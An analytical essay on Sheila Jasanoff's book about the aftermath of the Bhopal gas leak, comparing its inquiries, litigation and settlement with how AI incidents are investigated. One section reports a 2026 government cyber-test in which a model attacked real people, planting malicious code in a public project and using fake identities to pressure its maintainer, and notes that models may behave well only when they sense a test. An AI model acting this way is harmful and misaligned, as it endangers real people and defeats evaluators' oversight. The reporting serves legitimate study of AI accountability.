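# Sheila Jasanoff's Learning from Disaster: Bhopal and its lessons for AI incidents

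## The Bhopal disaster and the book about its aftermath

*Learning from Disaster: Risk Management After Bhopal* is a collection of twelve essays about the aftermath of the December 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the worst industrial accident on record. Sheila Jasanoff edited the collection, which the University of Pennsylvania Press published in 1994. Jasanoff trained as an environmental lawyer and works in science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies produce scientific knowledge and technology and how both change societies. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Sheila Jasanoff*, she was founding chair of a department at Cornell before she founded Harvard's programme in the field, and she received the Norwegian government's Holberg Prize in 2022.

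The essays are about a disaster at a chemical plant, but they are relevant to artificial intelligence because some of the work after a disaster is the same for any technology. People have to find out what happened, decide who is accountable, and change the rules. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does, though official definitions differ. It often involves both a developer, who builds the system, and a deployer, who puts it to use. These may be separate companies in different countries, like the two companies behind the Bhopal plant.

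### The accident

Union Carbide India, a partly owned subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide Corporation (Union Carbide), ran the plant. Dow Chemical has owned Union Carbide since 2001. The plant made the pesticide Sevin and stored liquid methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic and highly reactive chemical, in tanks. Mark Tully, who covered the disaster for the BBC from 1984, recalled in *The tragedy of a yellow mist and clouded judgement* (Times Higher Education, 1995) that Bhopal had drawn investment and migrants as a state capital. By the time of the leak, more than 30 per cent of its people lived in slums, many of them close to the plant. One of these slums, J. P. Nagar, was across the street from it. Jasanoff noted in *Bhopal's Trials of Knowledge and Ignorance* (2007) that J. P. Nagar's residents were mostly Muslims and low-caste Hindus.

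On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, water got into a tank of MIC and set off a violent reaction. Minutes after midnight, the chemical escaped as a gas and spread over the city. In the nearest slum, some people died in their sleep, and others woke to an acrid smell, choking, with burning eyes. How the water reached the tank is still disputed. Union Carbide blames sabotage, while the survivors blame negligence and poor maintenance.

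There is no agreed death toll. Jones, in *Corporate Killing*, a book that Bhopal campaigners keep online, gave estimates of 2,500 to 10,000 immediate deaths and cited reports that two people a week were still dying of the after-effects. Tully wrote of more than 3,500 killed and more than 150,000 injured. Jasanoff wrote in *Restoring reason* (2005) of up to 3,500 immediate deaths and up to 150,000 people permanently injured or disabled, and two years later of hundreds of thousands injured. In *Innovation's Dark Side*, an ASEE Prism review of a later Jasanoff book, Robin Tatu gave over 2,000 dead and 200,000 injured.

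Some of this spread comes from counting different things, such as deaths in the first days or deaths over the following decades. Similarly, a person who recovered after a month counts as injured but not as permanently disabled. The rest comes from missing records. Jasanoff wrote that the victims and their particular afflictions went unrecorded in the chaos after the leak, and Tully knew of no accurate count of the people who died later.

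### What the book set out to study

By 1994 researchers had written a great deal about Bhopal, which may be the most extensively studied industrial disaster in history, according to Combined Academic Publishers' description of the book. The same description notes that earlier studies had concentrated on the causes of the catastrophe, while Jasanoff and her contributors examined its consequences. Their inquiry is more open-ended than tracing causes back from the night of the leak, which can in principle be finished. It extends to court proceedings in New York, the reorganisation of a company, and laws in countries where no gas escaped.

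It also raises the question of who did the learning. Jasanoff put this question most clearly a decade later in *Restoring reason*, where she asked whether individuals or collectives learn and, if collectives do, how experience passes through groups whose membership keeps changing. Different groups can learn different things from the same disaster. For example, a company can learn how to limit its liability, and a legislature can learn how to write a reporting law.

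Jasanoff's contributors were not quite alone in turning to the aftermath. Jamie Cassels had published *The Uncertain Promise of Law: Lessons from Bhopal* in 1993. The reviewer for the *Stanford Environmental Law Journal*, in *Book Review* (1994), welcomed it partly because newspapers announce environmental disasters in bold headlines and then leave the outcome to the back pages, if they report it at all. Jasanoff's collection ranged more widely than the law. The library catalogue of the University of Southern Indiana lists the following chapters, grouped here by subject:

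| Subject | Author | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Sheila Jasanoff | Learning from disaster |
| The company | Wil Lepkowski | The restructuring of Union Carbide |
| India | Armin Rosencranz, Shyam Divan and Antony Scott | Legal and political repercussions in India |
| India | B. Bowonder, Jeanne X. Kasperson and Roger E. Kasperson | Industrial risk management in India since Bhopal |
| Other countries, and public information | Susan G. Hadden | Citizen participation in environmental policy making |
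| Other countries, and public information | Josée van Eijndhoven | Disaster prevention in Europe |
| Other countries, and public information | Frank N. Laird | Information and disaster prevention |
| Law | Marc Galanter | The transnational traffic in legal remedies |
| Law | Tom Durkin and William L. F. Felstiner | Bad arithmetic: disaster litigation as less than the sum of its parts |
| Victims | Michael R. Reich | Toxic politics and pollution victims in the third world |
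| International institutions and development | Peter M. Haas | The capacity of international institutions to manage Bhopal-like problems |
| International institutions and development | Paul Shrivastava | Societal contradictions and industrial crises |

The contributors disagreed about the case. According to Tully, Lepkowski held that Union Carbide won in the courts but was still badly damaged, and that it would have done better to accept an earlier settlement offer. Tully doubted that the Indian government could have agreed to that offer under the political pressure of the time. Rosencranz, Divan and Scott suggested that the victims may have minded the final settlement less than the campaign groups that opposed it did. Tully partly agreed, since he saw some protest for protest's sake, but he thought that without the activists the victims might not have been heard at all.

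Galanter, who wrote a chapter of the book, believed that the matter would have ended better in American courts. He had a stake in the question because the Indian government had employed him, as an expert on American injury and compensation law, to argue that its own courts could not handle the claims.

### Tully's review

Tully thought the book was valuable, mainly because he feared the public was forgetting the disaster. He had reported on the victims' demonstration in Bhopal on the tenth anniversary, and he doubted they could keep the memory alive much longer. He thought it fitting that almost all the contributors worked at American universities. He believed American readers needed to understand how much harm had come from a factory owned by a subsidiary of an American company, and how inadequate their country's response had been.

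Tully's summary of the contributors' conclusions is bleak. None of them argued that the settlement was adequate, or claimed that lawyers, doctors, social workers, international institutions or the environmental movement had learnt much that would help the victims of a future disaster. But Tully was asking about help for victims, and Jasanoff later cited the same volume for the point that regulatory change and institutional reform did follow the leak. American right-to-know laws on chemicals are the best-known example. Legislators and regulators therefore did learn something, though much of this learning happened far from Bhopal and did little for the people who had breathed the gas.

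Tully also expected the book to cover several topics that it left out. An American lawyer from the case had told him that the ruling sending the claims back to India set a precedent that let American multinationals make hazardous substances in poor countries without fear of American damages suits. No contributor made this point. None discussed the troubled distribution of the compensation money either, although Tully thought the protests about it were entirely justified. He also found it peculiar that the book omitted the continuing controversy over MIC's long-term health effects and the Indian government's refusal to publish its medical research. The book did cover some of the earlier medical dispute, though not the later years that concerned Tully. In 2005 Jasanoff cited three pages of it on the quarrel between doctors and victims over treatment in the days after the leak.

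He gave the most space to Paul Shrivastava, whose contribution he called the most profound. Shrivastava was born in Bhopal, had lived there for 23 years, and found the disaster "painfully personal". Shrivastava argued that if industrial development could produce such an event, and suffering that continued a decade later, people should question the whole pattern of development that poor countries were following. He called for a debate on whether market-driven industrialisation was desirable at all, compared with a more controlled kind that balanced growth against preserving the environment. He traced industrialism and consumerism to a Judeo-Christian habit of placing man above nature, and suggested that India stay faithful to *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence, and to its traditional respect for the natural world.

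Tully answered that this would be marvellous, but that Shrivastava had not shown how India could survive in an industrialised world. The objection is a fair one against the remedy, but it doesn't refute the diagnosis that a city had taken on a hazard as part of a bid for growth, and that the people living nearest to it, who were among the poorest, suffered most of the harm. Other contributors reached a similar conclusion without Shrivastava's philosophy. Tully noted that several of them implied there would be more disasters like Bhopal as India hurried to industrialise.

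### Jasanoff's later writing on Bhopal

Jasanoff kept returning to the case, though her interests changed over time. Jasanoff (2002), in *New Modernities*, took up the question that Shrivastava had raised, but without his appeal to tradition. She argued that policymakers treat "development" as a neutral term even though it involves many choices about power and history, and she cited the 1994 volume on the problems that arise when societies must live with technologies they had no part in designing. These problems are central to what later writers on hazard call risk transfer, the movement of a danger through trade or investment to people who had little say in creating it. In a 2003 essay, Jasanoff placed Bhopal among the "normal accidents" that the sociologist Charles Perrow had forecast for complex technological systems. She proposed that governments supplement prediction with "technologies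 of humility", methods for assessing what they do not know, with attention to framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

Jasanoff first visited Bhopal in the summer of 2004, after writing about it on and off for nearly twenty years. The plant stood abandoned behind a new fence, and cows grazed in the grounds. She wrote two essays as a result of the visit. In *Restoring reason* she compared India's search for the causes of Bhopal with Britain's inquiry into mad cow disease and the American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The comparison helped her develop her idea of civic epistemology, a political community's shared ways of deciding which public claims to knowledge are credible. She also suggested that the failure to agree on an account of Bhopal might itself be a form of learning, because it kept people from forgetting, though this kind of learning may do little for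 patients waiting for treatment.

The 2007 essay is about the asymmetry between Union Carbide's production technology, which moved from America to India with little hindrance, and legal responsibility, which India tried and failed to send back. Jasanoff's 2014 chapter *Vulnerability and Development*, in a volume on vulnerability in technological cultures, deals with what its subtitle calls Bhopal's lasting legacy. Tatu reports that *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) presents the case as a stark demonstration of how limited liability favours multinational corporations over individuals. Nobody ever had to answer for the factory's design or for the decision to let it stand in such a crowded district.

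### What Jasanoff has said about AI

Most of Jasanoff's statements on AI date from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics called the plan unworkable and likely to hold back useful work. Writing for HKS Magazine that year, Jasanoff disagreed with both sides. She cared less about the length of a pause than about what people would do with it.

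Jasanoff's precedent was the moratorium of 1974, when molecular biologists voluntarily held back from experiments with recombinant DNA. She argued that this episode, which many regard as a success, gave scientists the standing to claim that they alone should regulate their research, and that they then defined the risks too narrowly. They worried about accidental releases, while the public also cared about what it was being asked to eat and what sort of farming seemed natural. She also criticized the usual American approach, which leaves inventors free until somebody shows a plausible threat to health or safety. She thought AI had too many uses for this approach, which may suit a fairly self-contained technology such as a vaccine. She wanted AI back on the agenda of deliberative democracy, and expected this to take much longer than six months. At a University of Chicago event, reported in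 UChicago News' *How do we define human rights in the age of A.I.?*, she recommended "deliberate slowness" and asked who pays for some kinds of machine intelligence and not others.

In the Harvard Gazette's 2024 podcast *Is AI friend or foe?*, Jasanoff said that people who warn of extinction seldom specify the pathway, whereas those who promise benefits are quite specific. She also argued that societies chronically underinvest in monitoring: "Brakes are not as exciting as accelerators." The computer scientist Martin Wattenberg replied that a safe driver needs more than brakes, above all a clear view of the road and working instruments. Jasanoff did not really dispute this, but her point was about money and attention. She observed that industry started investing in waste management much later than in production, and only after some very big disasters, and gave the example of nuclear waste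 around weapons plants.

Her more recent remarks are broader. In November 2025 she gave the Clarendon Law Lectures at Oxford, including one titled "Time and Responsibility" (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, 2025). A student podcast recorded around the lectures touched on AI (Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, *Science, Technology and the Law*, 2026). In March 2026 her Harvard programme held a town hall on AI and democracy, and the unsigned abstract called for democratic control of AI development (Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, *The Future Must Be Human*, 2026). She told an interviewer that it is never too late for a society to think about the direction of technological change (Harvard Magazine, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*). She also warned that access to information does not by itself give citizens influence, since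 intellectual property rights close off many areas of knowledge and people on the margins are rarely in a position to shape decisions.

Jasanoff does not appear to have applied Bhopal to AI herself. The 2023 essay, the 2024 podcast and the Harvard Magazine interview never mention Bhopal, even where it would have helped her argument, as with monitoring. She may have drawn the link in a lecture or in conversation, but judging by the published evidence, comparing the aftermath of Bhopal with that of an AI incident extends her work, and people who make the comparison have to defend it themselves.

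Other scholars have compared Bhopal with AI, mainly to study causes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into classes), group it with Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the *Challenger* explosion. They argue that people knew the hazards beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons, so these were not freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions in complex systems. This is hard to reconcile with Perrow's label, which Jasanoff had borrowed in 2003, because Perrow's theory holds that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that serious accidents will happen even under careful management. After an AI incident, an investigator should look for ignored warnings if Kroll and colleagues are right, but should examine the design of the whole system if Perrow is. The remedies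 that Kroll and colleagues propose include traceability, meaning that an organisation should be able to show who was responsible for which requirement, though an inquiry can use such a record only if somebody kept it before the accident.

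## Establishing what happened

An accident inquiry depends on early choices about who secures the evidence, who investigates, whose knowledge counts, and when the work ends. At Bhopal, a company and a government made most of these choices, and both had a stake in the findings. According to Eckerman and Børsen's *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, Union Carbide owned 50.9 per cent of Union Carbide India, and Indian investors, including the national government and banks it controlled, held the rest. The state government had set aside a zone south-east of the town for hazardous industry, but then made an exception for the MIC unit.

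The Indian state took control of medical and legal fact-finding soon after the leak, but Jasanoff found it unwilling or unable to make its findings authoritative. The company, Indian government scientists, trade unions, campaign groups, foreign doctors and former employees each published their own account. Some evidence never existed, because nobody at the plant had logged the tank's temperature and police put some of the bodies in the river without registering them.

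### How the water got into the tank

Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately put water directly into the tank. It cites a 1988 report by the consultancy Arthur D. Little. The report's author ruled out an accident and, as Jasanoff noted, blamed the Indian government for preventing an immediate full investigation.

The rival account starts with routine maintenance. A supervisor from another unit, unfamiliar with this one, told untrained workers to flush the pipes with a hose. Nobody inserted the disc that should have stopped water from flowing the wrong way. Union Carbide answers that this water could not have reached the tank. Activists reply that it got there through an extra connecting pipe, and that a saboteur would have died on the spot. Eckerman and Børsen add that the worker in question has since identified himself, and that nobody has sued him.

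Neither side has proved its case about how water entered the MIC tank, but much of the negligence charge doesn't depend on the answer. Union Carbide's own investigators reported in 1985 that the cooling system and the scrubber for escaping gas were out of use that night. The tank's high-temperature alarm did not work, and the tank meant to take its contents in an emergency was not empty. Sabotage could explain the water, but not why most of the equipment that should have limited the damage was out of action.

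### The dispute over treatment

Relief workers who reached Bhopal soon after the leak reported that sodium thiosulfate, an antidote to cyanide poisoning, was the only treatment that seemed to help. Its apparent success suggested that MIC had broken down into cyanide in the victims' bodies, but government doctors denied that this had happened. According to Jasanoff, the authorities blocked distribution of the antidote and arrested physicians who offered it, causing distrust that lasted into the 21st century.

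The chemical evidence does not fully support either side. MIC gives off hydrogen cyanide at high temperatures, and the government's Indian Council of Medical Research found hydrogen cyanide in autopsy samples, along with compounds derived from MIC. This counts against the claim by Union Carbide and government scientists that MIC could not pass from the lungs into the blood. But Eckerman and Børsen themselves think it improbable that cyanide spread widely in the air, and cyanide in the dead does not show how many survivors the antidote would have helped. One of the best ways to find out was for doctors to treat many patients and record the results, but the government stopped the treatment.

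Union Carbide added to the confusion. Its 1976 manual warned that MIC acted like tear gas but was many times more lethal, yet after the leak, company doctors said it was just like tear gas. MIC was so dangerous to handle that researchers had not studied lower doses, so nobody could say much about their effects.

### When the official inquiry ended

The Indian government settled the victims' claims against Union Carbide in 1989, which also ended official inquiry into the facts. The compensation case never went to trial, so no judge in that case weighed the sabotage theory against the charge of negligence. The medical council ended its follow-up studies in 1994. Jasanoff pointed out that ten years was too short for slow diseases such as cancer to appear fully, and that many children of exposed people had not yet been born.

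Doctors already had good reason to expect lasting harm. In 1986 C. R. Krishna Murti, the head of a commission on the accident, estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 people had persistent disabilities. An international medical commission that met in 1994 found that people who lived closest to the plant had severe long-term illness, which for some grew worse over time. Those who lived a little farther away, or who had slept on upper floors, recovered better.

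Evidence about people exposed before birth came much later. McCord and colleagues (2023, *BMJ Open*) used general household surveys rather than a register of victims. They compared people who were in the womb near Bhopal at the time of the leak with people born in other years and people who lived farther away. If those born just after the leak differed from other birth years only near Bhopal, the gas is the most likely reason. The main survey, from 2015 and 2016, covered about 41,000 women and 7,000 men in Madhya Pradesh, and they also used one from 1999. Men exposed before birth were more likely to have a disability that affected their work, and three decades after the leak they had higher rates of cancer and less education. A change in the ratio of boys to girls born in 1985 suggested effects up to 100 kilometres away.

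The cancer finding needs particular caution. The sample included seven thousand men aged 15 to 54, or about 175 for each year of birth across the whole state, and only some of them lived near Bhopal. The surveys also recorded where people lived but not how much gas their mothers had breathed. The study is therefore better evidence that the disaster harmed the next generation than of how large that harm was.

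### Civic epistemology in three countries

Jasanoff used the concept of civic epistemology and her comparison with Britain and the United States to explain why India never agreed on an account of Bhopal. She argued that an official explanation persuades people when it is produced the way they think such knowledge should be produced.

The British case is BSE, or "mad cow" disease, which appeared in cattle in the mid-1980s. The agriculture ministry and its scientific advisers told the public that the risk to people was too small to worry about. In March 1996 the health secretary announced ten deaths from a human form of the disease. After a change of government, a senior judge, Lord Phillips, led a public inquiry that reported in 2000. His committee judged the advisers by a standard of common sense. The advisers had recommended steps to keep babies, but no one else, from eating the brain or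 spinal cord of cattle that were infected but not yet visibly ill. The committee thought this unreasonable, since adults were at some risk too. It criticised the ministry's secrecy, but told readers hoping for "villains or scapegoats" that they would be disappointed.

In the United States, the bipartisan 9/11 Commission looked for failures of analysis. It concluded that intelligence agencies had not shared what they knew, and recommended a single national director of intelligence. It also blamed a failure of imagination, but the steps it said officials should have taken were standard risk analysis.

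Jasanoff set out the differences along five dimensions:

| Dimension | India | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people make public knowledge | Contention, led by social movements | Through trusted public servants | Competition between interests |
| How they hold its makers to account | Politics | Trust and relationships | Distrust and law |
| How they demonstrate a claim | Elite knowledge against lived experience | Common-sense evidence | Social and technical experiments |
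| What they accept as objective | A contested "view from somewhere" | A negotiated "view from everywhere" | An analytic "view from nowhere" |
| What makes someone an expert | Institutional or political position | Experience | Formal methods of analysis |

A view from somewhere openly belongs to a political side. A view from everywhere is a consensus with no serious dissenters. A view from nowhere, a phrase Jasanoff took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is an analysis from which the experts have removed all interests.

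Each country's approach made some things easier to see than others. In India, survivors could keep their suffering in public view. Three activists used a hunger strike to persuade the government that people could still sue Dow over pollution around the plant. But nobody could settle a factual dispute, because each side trusted only its own experts. The Phillips committee did settle most of the facts, but it respected public servants and so was reluctant to question the kind of expertise they represented. The 9/11 commissioners all agreed, partly because they avoided partisan questions. Richard Posner, a judge who reviewed their report, objected that no central office could process so much intelligence.

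The comparison can't show that national culture produced these differences. Jasanoff has one disaster for each country, and the three differ greatly: a leak that killed thousands in a night, a disease that spread over a decade, and a deliberate attack. The Indian government was in litigation with a foreign company and might have been liable itself, which could discourage a candid inquiry in any country. Jasanoff acknowledges this in a footnote. In Britain, by contrast, the new government was examining its opponents' decisions. A stronger test would compare similar accidents in different countries, or several accidents in the same one. Jasanoff's five dimensions come from earlier comparative research, but that research covered mostly Western countries, so the Indian column relies heavily on a single case.

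Jasanoff also thinks India's lack of an agreed account showed that such an event had no managerial solution. Her idea that this counts as learning has some support, since in 2004 she found the victims still campaigning and still winning concessions, despite Tully's fears. But if both agreement and lasting disagreement count as learning, it's hard to say what failure to learn would look like. The argument could also make a government that simply declined to investigate look better than it should.

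### Known hazards and the case for technical work

Civic epistemology is about how people explain a disaster afterwards, while Kroll and colleagues focus more on what organisations knew beforehand. They describe recurring faults such as constant haste, managers who discourage bad news, and incentives that put growth ahead of caution. They list Bhopal in their abstract but leave it out of the body of the paper, where their worked examples include Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX.

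Even so, the history of the Bhopal plant supports them. In May 1982, Union Carbide's safety auditors counted 61 hazards, 30 of them major, and criticised the safety equipment, training and maintenance reports. The trade union distributed 6,000 posters about the dangers, and a union leader went on hunger strike at the factory entrance. Eckerman and Børsen report that officials responded by dismissing the union leaders. However, the auditors had written that they saw no imminent danger and nothing that needed immediate correction.

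Kroll and colleagues use this kind of history to criticise much current work on AI safety. They treat alignment (making a model act as its developers intend), benchmarks and filters as work on single components. They argue that such work may be necessary but can't establish safety, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Safety depends on the whole system, including managers, incentives and regulators. They say they don't dismiss technical work but want to place it within this larger system.

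There is a good case for technical work even on their terms, since they would rather remove a hazard by design than add controls to contain it. A different chemical process could have removed the hazard at Bhopal. Union Carbide made the same pesticide without MIC until 1973, when it switched for economic reasons. A model that did not try to deceive people would be a similar remedy, because there would be no deception to catch. Developers can't yet build such a model reliably, and even if they could, managers would have to choose it over a cheaper or more capable one.

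### The July 2026 test incident

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives some support to both sides. In July 2026, the institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. To measure what the models could do, staff gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous activity. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

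The institute that held the evidence had also created the conditions for the incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, dates the behaviour to 25–28 July. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on the last day and stopped the tests within about an hour. They admitted that they had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Some of the instructions also contained errors that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules. Kroll and colleagues would expect these organisational failings.

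The model, though, also appears to have contributed. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in their 44 runs combined. The same organisation ran all the tests, so weak supervision alone can't account for the difference. But some of the other models may have behaved better only because they were less capable.

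Anthropic first said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, both Anthropic and UK AISI were looking at the model itself. On the same day, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two accounts agree on the central facts, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This is already more agreement than Union Carbide and the Indian government reached. It helped that both organisations could read the transcripts of what Mythos 5 had done.

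The organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave badly in ordinary use.

In August the institute could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. To find out more, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation, changed some of the details and questioned the model about what its task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.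 UK AISI found that telling the model in these replays that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

No chemical inquiry could run replays like these. Chemists can repeat a reaction in a laboratory, but nobody could rerun the night shift at Bhopal with a different supervisor to see whether the tank still leaked. The replays are good evidence against the simplest excuse, that the model made an honest mistake about where it was. They can't prove what happened inside the model in July, because its written reasoning may not be what drove its actions. The replayed targets were also simulated, whatever the model was told about them. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when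 a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

### Access for outside evaluators

Both October accounts came from organisations with something to lose. In August, the institute had said it also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though the two were still working out its scope. Meanwhile, the institute had searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

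An earlier set of incidents at Anthropic shows why an outside review is useful even before it begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Staff found a fourth case, in transcripts the search had missed, only when they were collecting material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Unlike the investigators at Bhopal, who had too few records, Anthropic had far more than people could read. It used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the search depended on how well Claude could judge the behaviour of models like itself.

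For those earlier incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period in question and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. In October 2026 the company announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

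These terms let outsiders see the evidence, which Bhopal's survivors never could because the Indian government would not publish its medical research. But the companies still have a say in what readers see, and they can also have a say in how long an inquiry lasts. METR's agreement on the earlier Anthropic incidents runs for eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees.

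## Holding a foreign company to account

Victims can rarely make a company open its records without a court order. For about a year, it looked as though an American court, which had strong powers to order disclosure, would hear the Bhopal claims. The outcome depended on who represented the victims, which company they sued and in which country, and whether they settled. No court ever gave a final ruling on whether Union Carbide was liable for the leak.

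### Who spoke for the victims

American injury lawyers rushed to Bhopal after the leak, in what Galanter called "the great ambulance chase". India forbids lawyers to work for a share of the winnings, but according to the Stanford *Book Review* of Cassels's study, one Washington lawyer avoided this rule by having clients agree to pay him according to American custom. Within months the lawyers claimed to represent more than 500,000 people. Cassels thought they had helped to break a habit of legal resignation in India, but had put more effort into gaining control of the cases than into pursuing them.

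In March 1985 India's parliament passed the Bhopal Act, which made the government the only legal representative of the victims, in India and abroad. The Act relied on *parens patriae*, the doctrine that lets a state act in law for people it regards as unable to act for themselves. Victims could keep their own lawyers, but the government controlled the claims.

There was a good case for the government suing on the victims' behalf. The people nearest the plant were poor, and a national government could face a multinational on more equal terms. But the government had its own interests to protect, because public institutions owned part of Union Carbide India and officials had licensed and inspected the plant. Murphy-Medley (2001), in *Exportation of Risk*, adds that the authorities had recently given squatters around the factory legal title to their land. Union Carbide later used such facts in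 court to argue that the state knew the dangers and had let the slums grow anyway. A private lawyer could have sued the government along with the company, which the government would not do while it controlled the case.

### Parent or subsidiary

The government sued Union Carbide, which had far more money than its Indian subsidiary. Company law made this difficult because it treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate legal persons, and the parent is not normally liable for the subsidiary's debts. India's lawyers therefore proposed a theory of multinational enterprise liability. They argued that a multinational has one purpose, one organisation and one pool of resources, so the law should treat it as a single agent and hold the parent liable for a subsidiary's carelessness.

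Union Carbide replied to the Bhopal court in December 1986 that "there is no concept known to law as 'multinational corporation'". Jasanoff recounts that the Indian Law Institute mocked this as an "ontological negation", in which a global company denied its own existence.

The company's reply described existing law fairly, but it did not rule out a case against the parent. Murphy-Medley describes how Union Carbide supplied the plant's basic design, supervised its engineering, defined its operating procedures and approved its budget. The sister plant in West Virginia had computerised data loggers that the Bhopal plant lacked. A court that accepted these facts could have found the parent itself negligent without any new legal theory. Union Carbide answered that Indian managers ran the plant under Indian regulation.

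Cassels suggested a compromise. Courts would presume the parent company liable unless it could show that the host country had kept it from controlling the subsidiary, required the dangerous practice, or agreed to limit its liability. The Stanford reviewer doubted that this would prevent another Bhopal, because a poor country desperate for industry might still accept the danger. A government can agree to a hazard without asking the people who live beside it and bear the risk.

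### An American or an Indian court

Union Carbide asked the federal court in New York to dismiss the claims under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. An American judge first asks whether the foreign court is available and adequate, then weighs practical matters, such as where the witnesses and documents are, and each country's interest in the dispute. In 1981 the US Supreme Court had made dismissal easier by giving less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court, and little weight to whether the law abroad was less generous to plaintiffs.

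The Indian government told the New York court that India's own courts could not handle the case, while the American company praised them. Galanter supplied the government's evidence. He surveyed Indian injury cases from 1975 to 1984 and found that very long delays were routine even in simple ones. He also found that, unlike American judges, Indian judges had not developed the law in response to industrial disasters.

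Judge John F. Keenan dismissed the claims on 12 May 1986. Most of the evidence was in India, and Indian agencies had licensed, regulated and monitored the plant. Keenan thought Indian law capable of innovation and cited the Bhopal Act as proof. He also wrote that keeping the case would be "another example of imperialism", in which an American court imposed its standards on a developing nation.

Cassels objected that Keenan had partly decided the merits of the case by stressing India's control of the plant. Keenan had reasoned that India must have weighed its need for pesticide against the risks, which Cassels read as a claim that the country had accepted the danger. Cassels thought a multinational's lawyers would conclude that the company should keep strategic control at headquarters but leave operations to local managers and safety to the host government.

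Keenan attached three conditions to the dismissal. Union Carbide had to accept the jurisdiction of Indian courts and give up any defence based on time limits. It had to pay any final Indian judgment that met minimum standards of fair procedure. It also had to disclose evidence under the broad American rules. In January 1987 an appeals court upheld the dismissal and the first condition but struck out the other two, so the victims could not sue in the American court or rely on its disclosure rules.

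This ruling underlies the asymmetry Jasanoff described, in which technology crossed the border more easily than legal responsibility did. She thought India was doubly dependent, because it had imported the company's technology and then had to accept American ideas of corporate law. In New York, Union Carbide had praised Indian courts, but in Bhopal it opposed the legal innovations that might have offset its advantage over the victims.

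### What the Indian courts did

Keenan's trust in Indian judges had some basis. In December 1985, oleum (fuming sulphuric acid) leaked from a factory in Delhi. A year later, in *M. C. Mehta v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India created a doctrine of absolute liability for hazardous industry. Under the older English rule of strict liability, a company could escape liability by showing that a stranger or an act of God had caused the accident. The Indian court removed these exceptions. It also held that damages should rise with the size and wealth of the enterprise, to deter even large companies.

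This doctrine would have made the sabotage theory, which the victims and the company still dispute, largely irrelevant to compensation. Union Carbide would have had to pay even if it proved that a worker let the water in. But the court announced the doctrine two years after the leak, and the case was settled before any final ruling on whether it applied to Union Carbide.

The judges in Bhopal's district were bold too. On 17 December 1987, Judge M. W. Deo ordered Union Carbide to pay $270 million in interim compensation before any trial, including $15,385 to the next of kin of each person killed. On appeal, Judge S. K. Seth accepted that a court could award interim damages because the victims' case was strong enough on its face. The company appealed again, to the Supreme Court.

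But Galanter was right about delay. Union Carbide used an Indian statute of 1855 to demand full details of every claimant's injuries, which slowed the case further. By January 1993, eight years after the leak, no victim had received final compensation. Galanter's survey shows that Indian courts were slow, but a trial in New York might have been slow too, and American judges could still have found that the parent was not responsible for its subsidiary.

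### The settlement and its arithmetic

On 14 February 1989 the Supreme Court ordered a settlement of $470 million, about a seventh of the $3.3 billion the government had claimed. Jasanoff dates the government's acceptance to May 1989, possibly because the court explained its reasons on 4 May. The judges admitted they had lost the chance to decide important legal questions, but thought that tens of thousands of suffering people could not wait.

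The amount per person depends heavily on how many people one counts:

| People counted | Number | Settlement per person |
|---|---|---|
| The court's estimate of 2,660 deaths and 30,000 to 40,000 injuries | 32,660 to 42,660 | About $11,000 to $14,400 |
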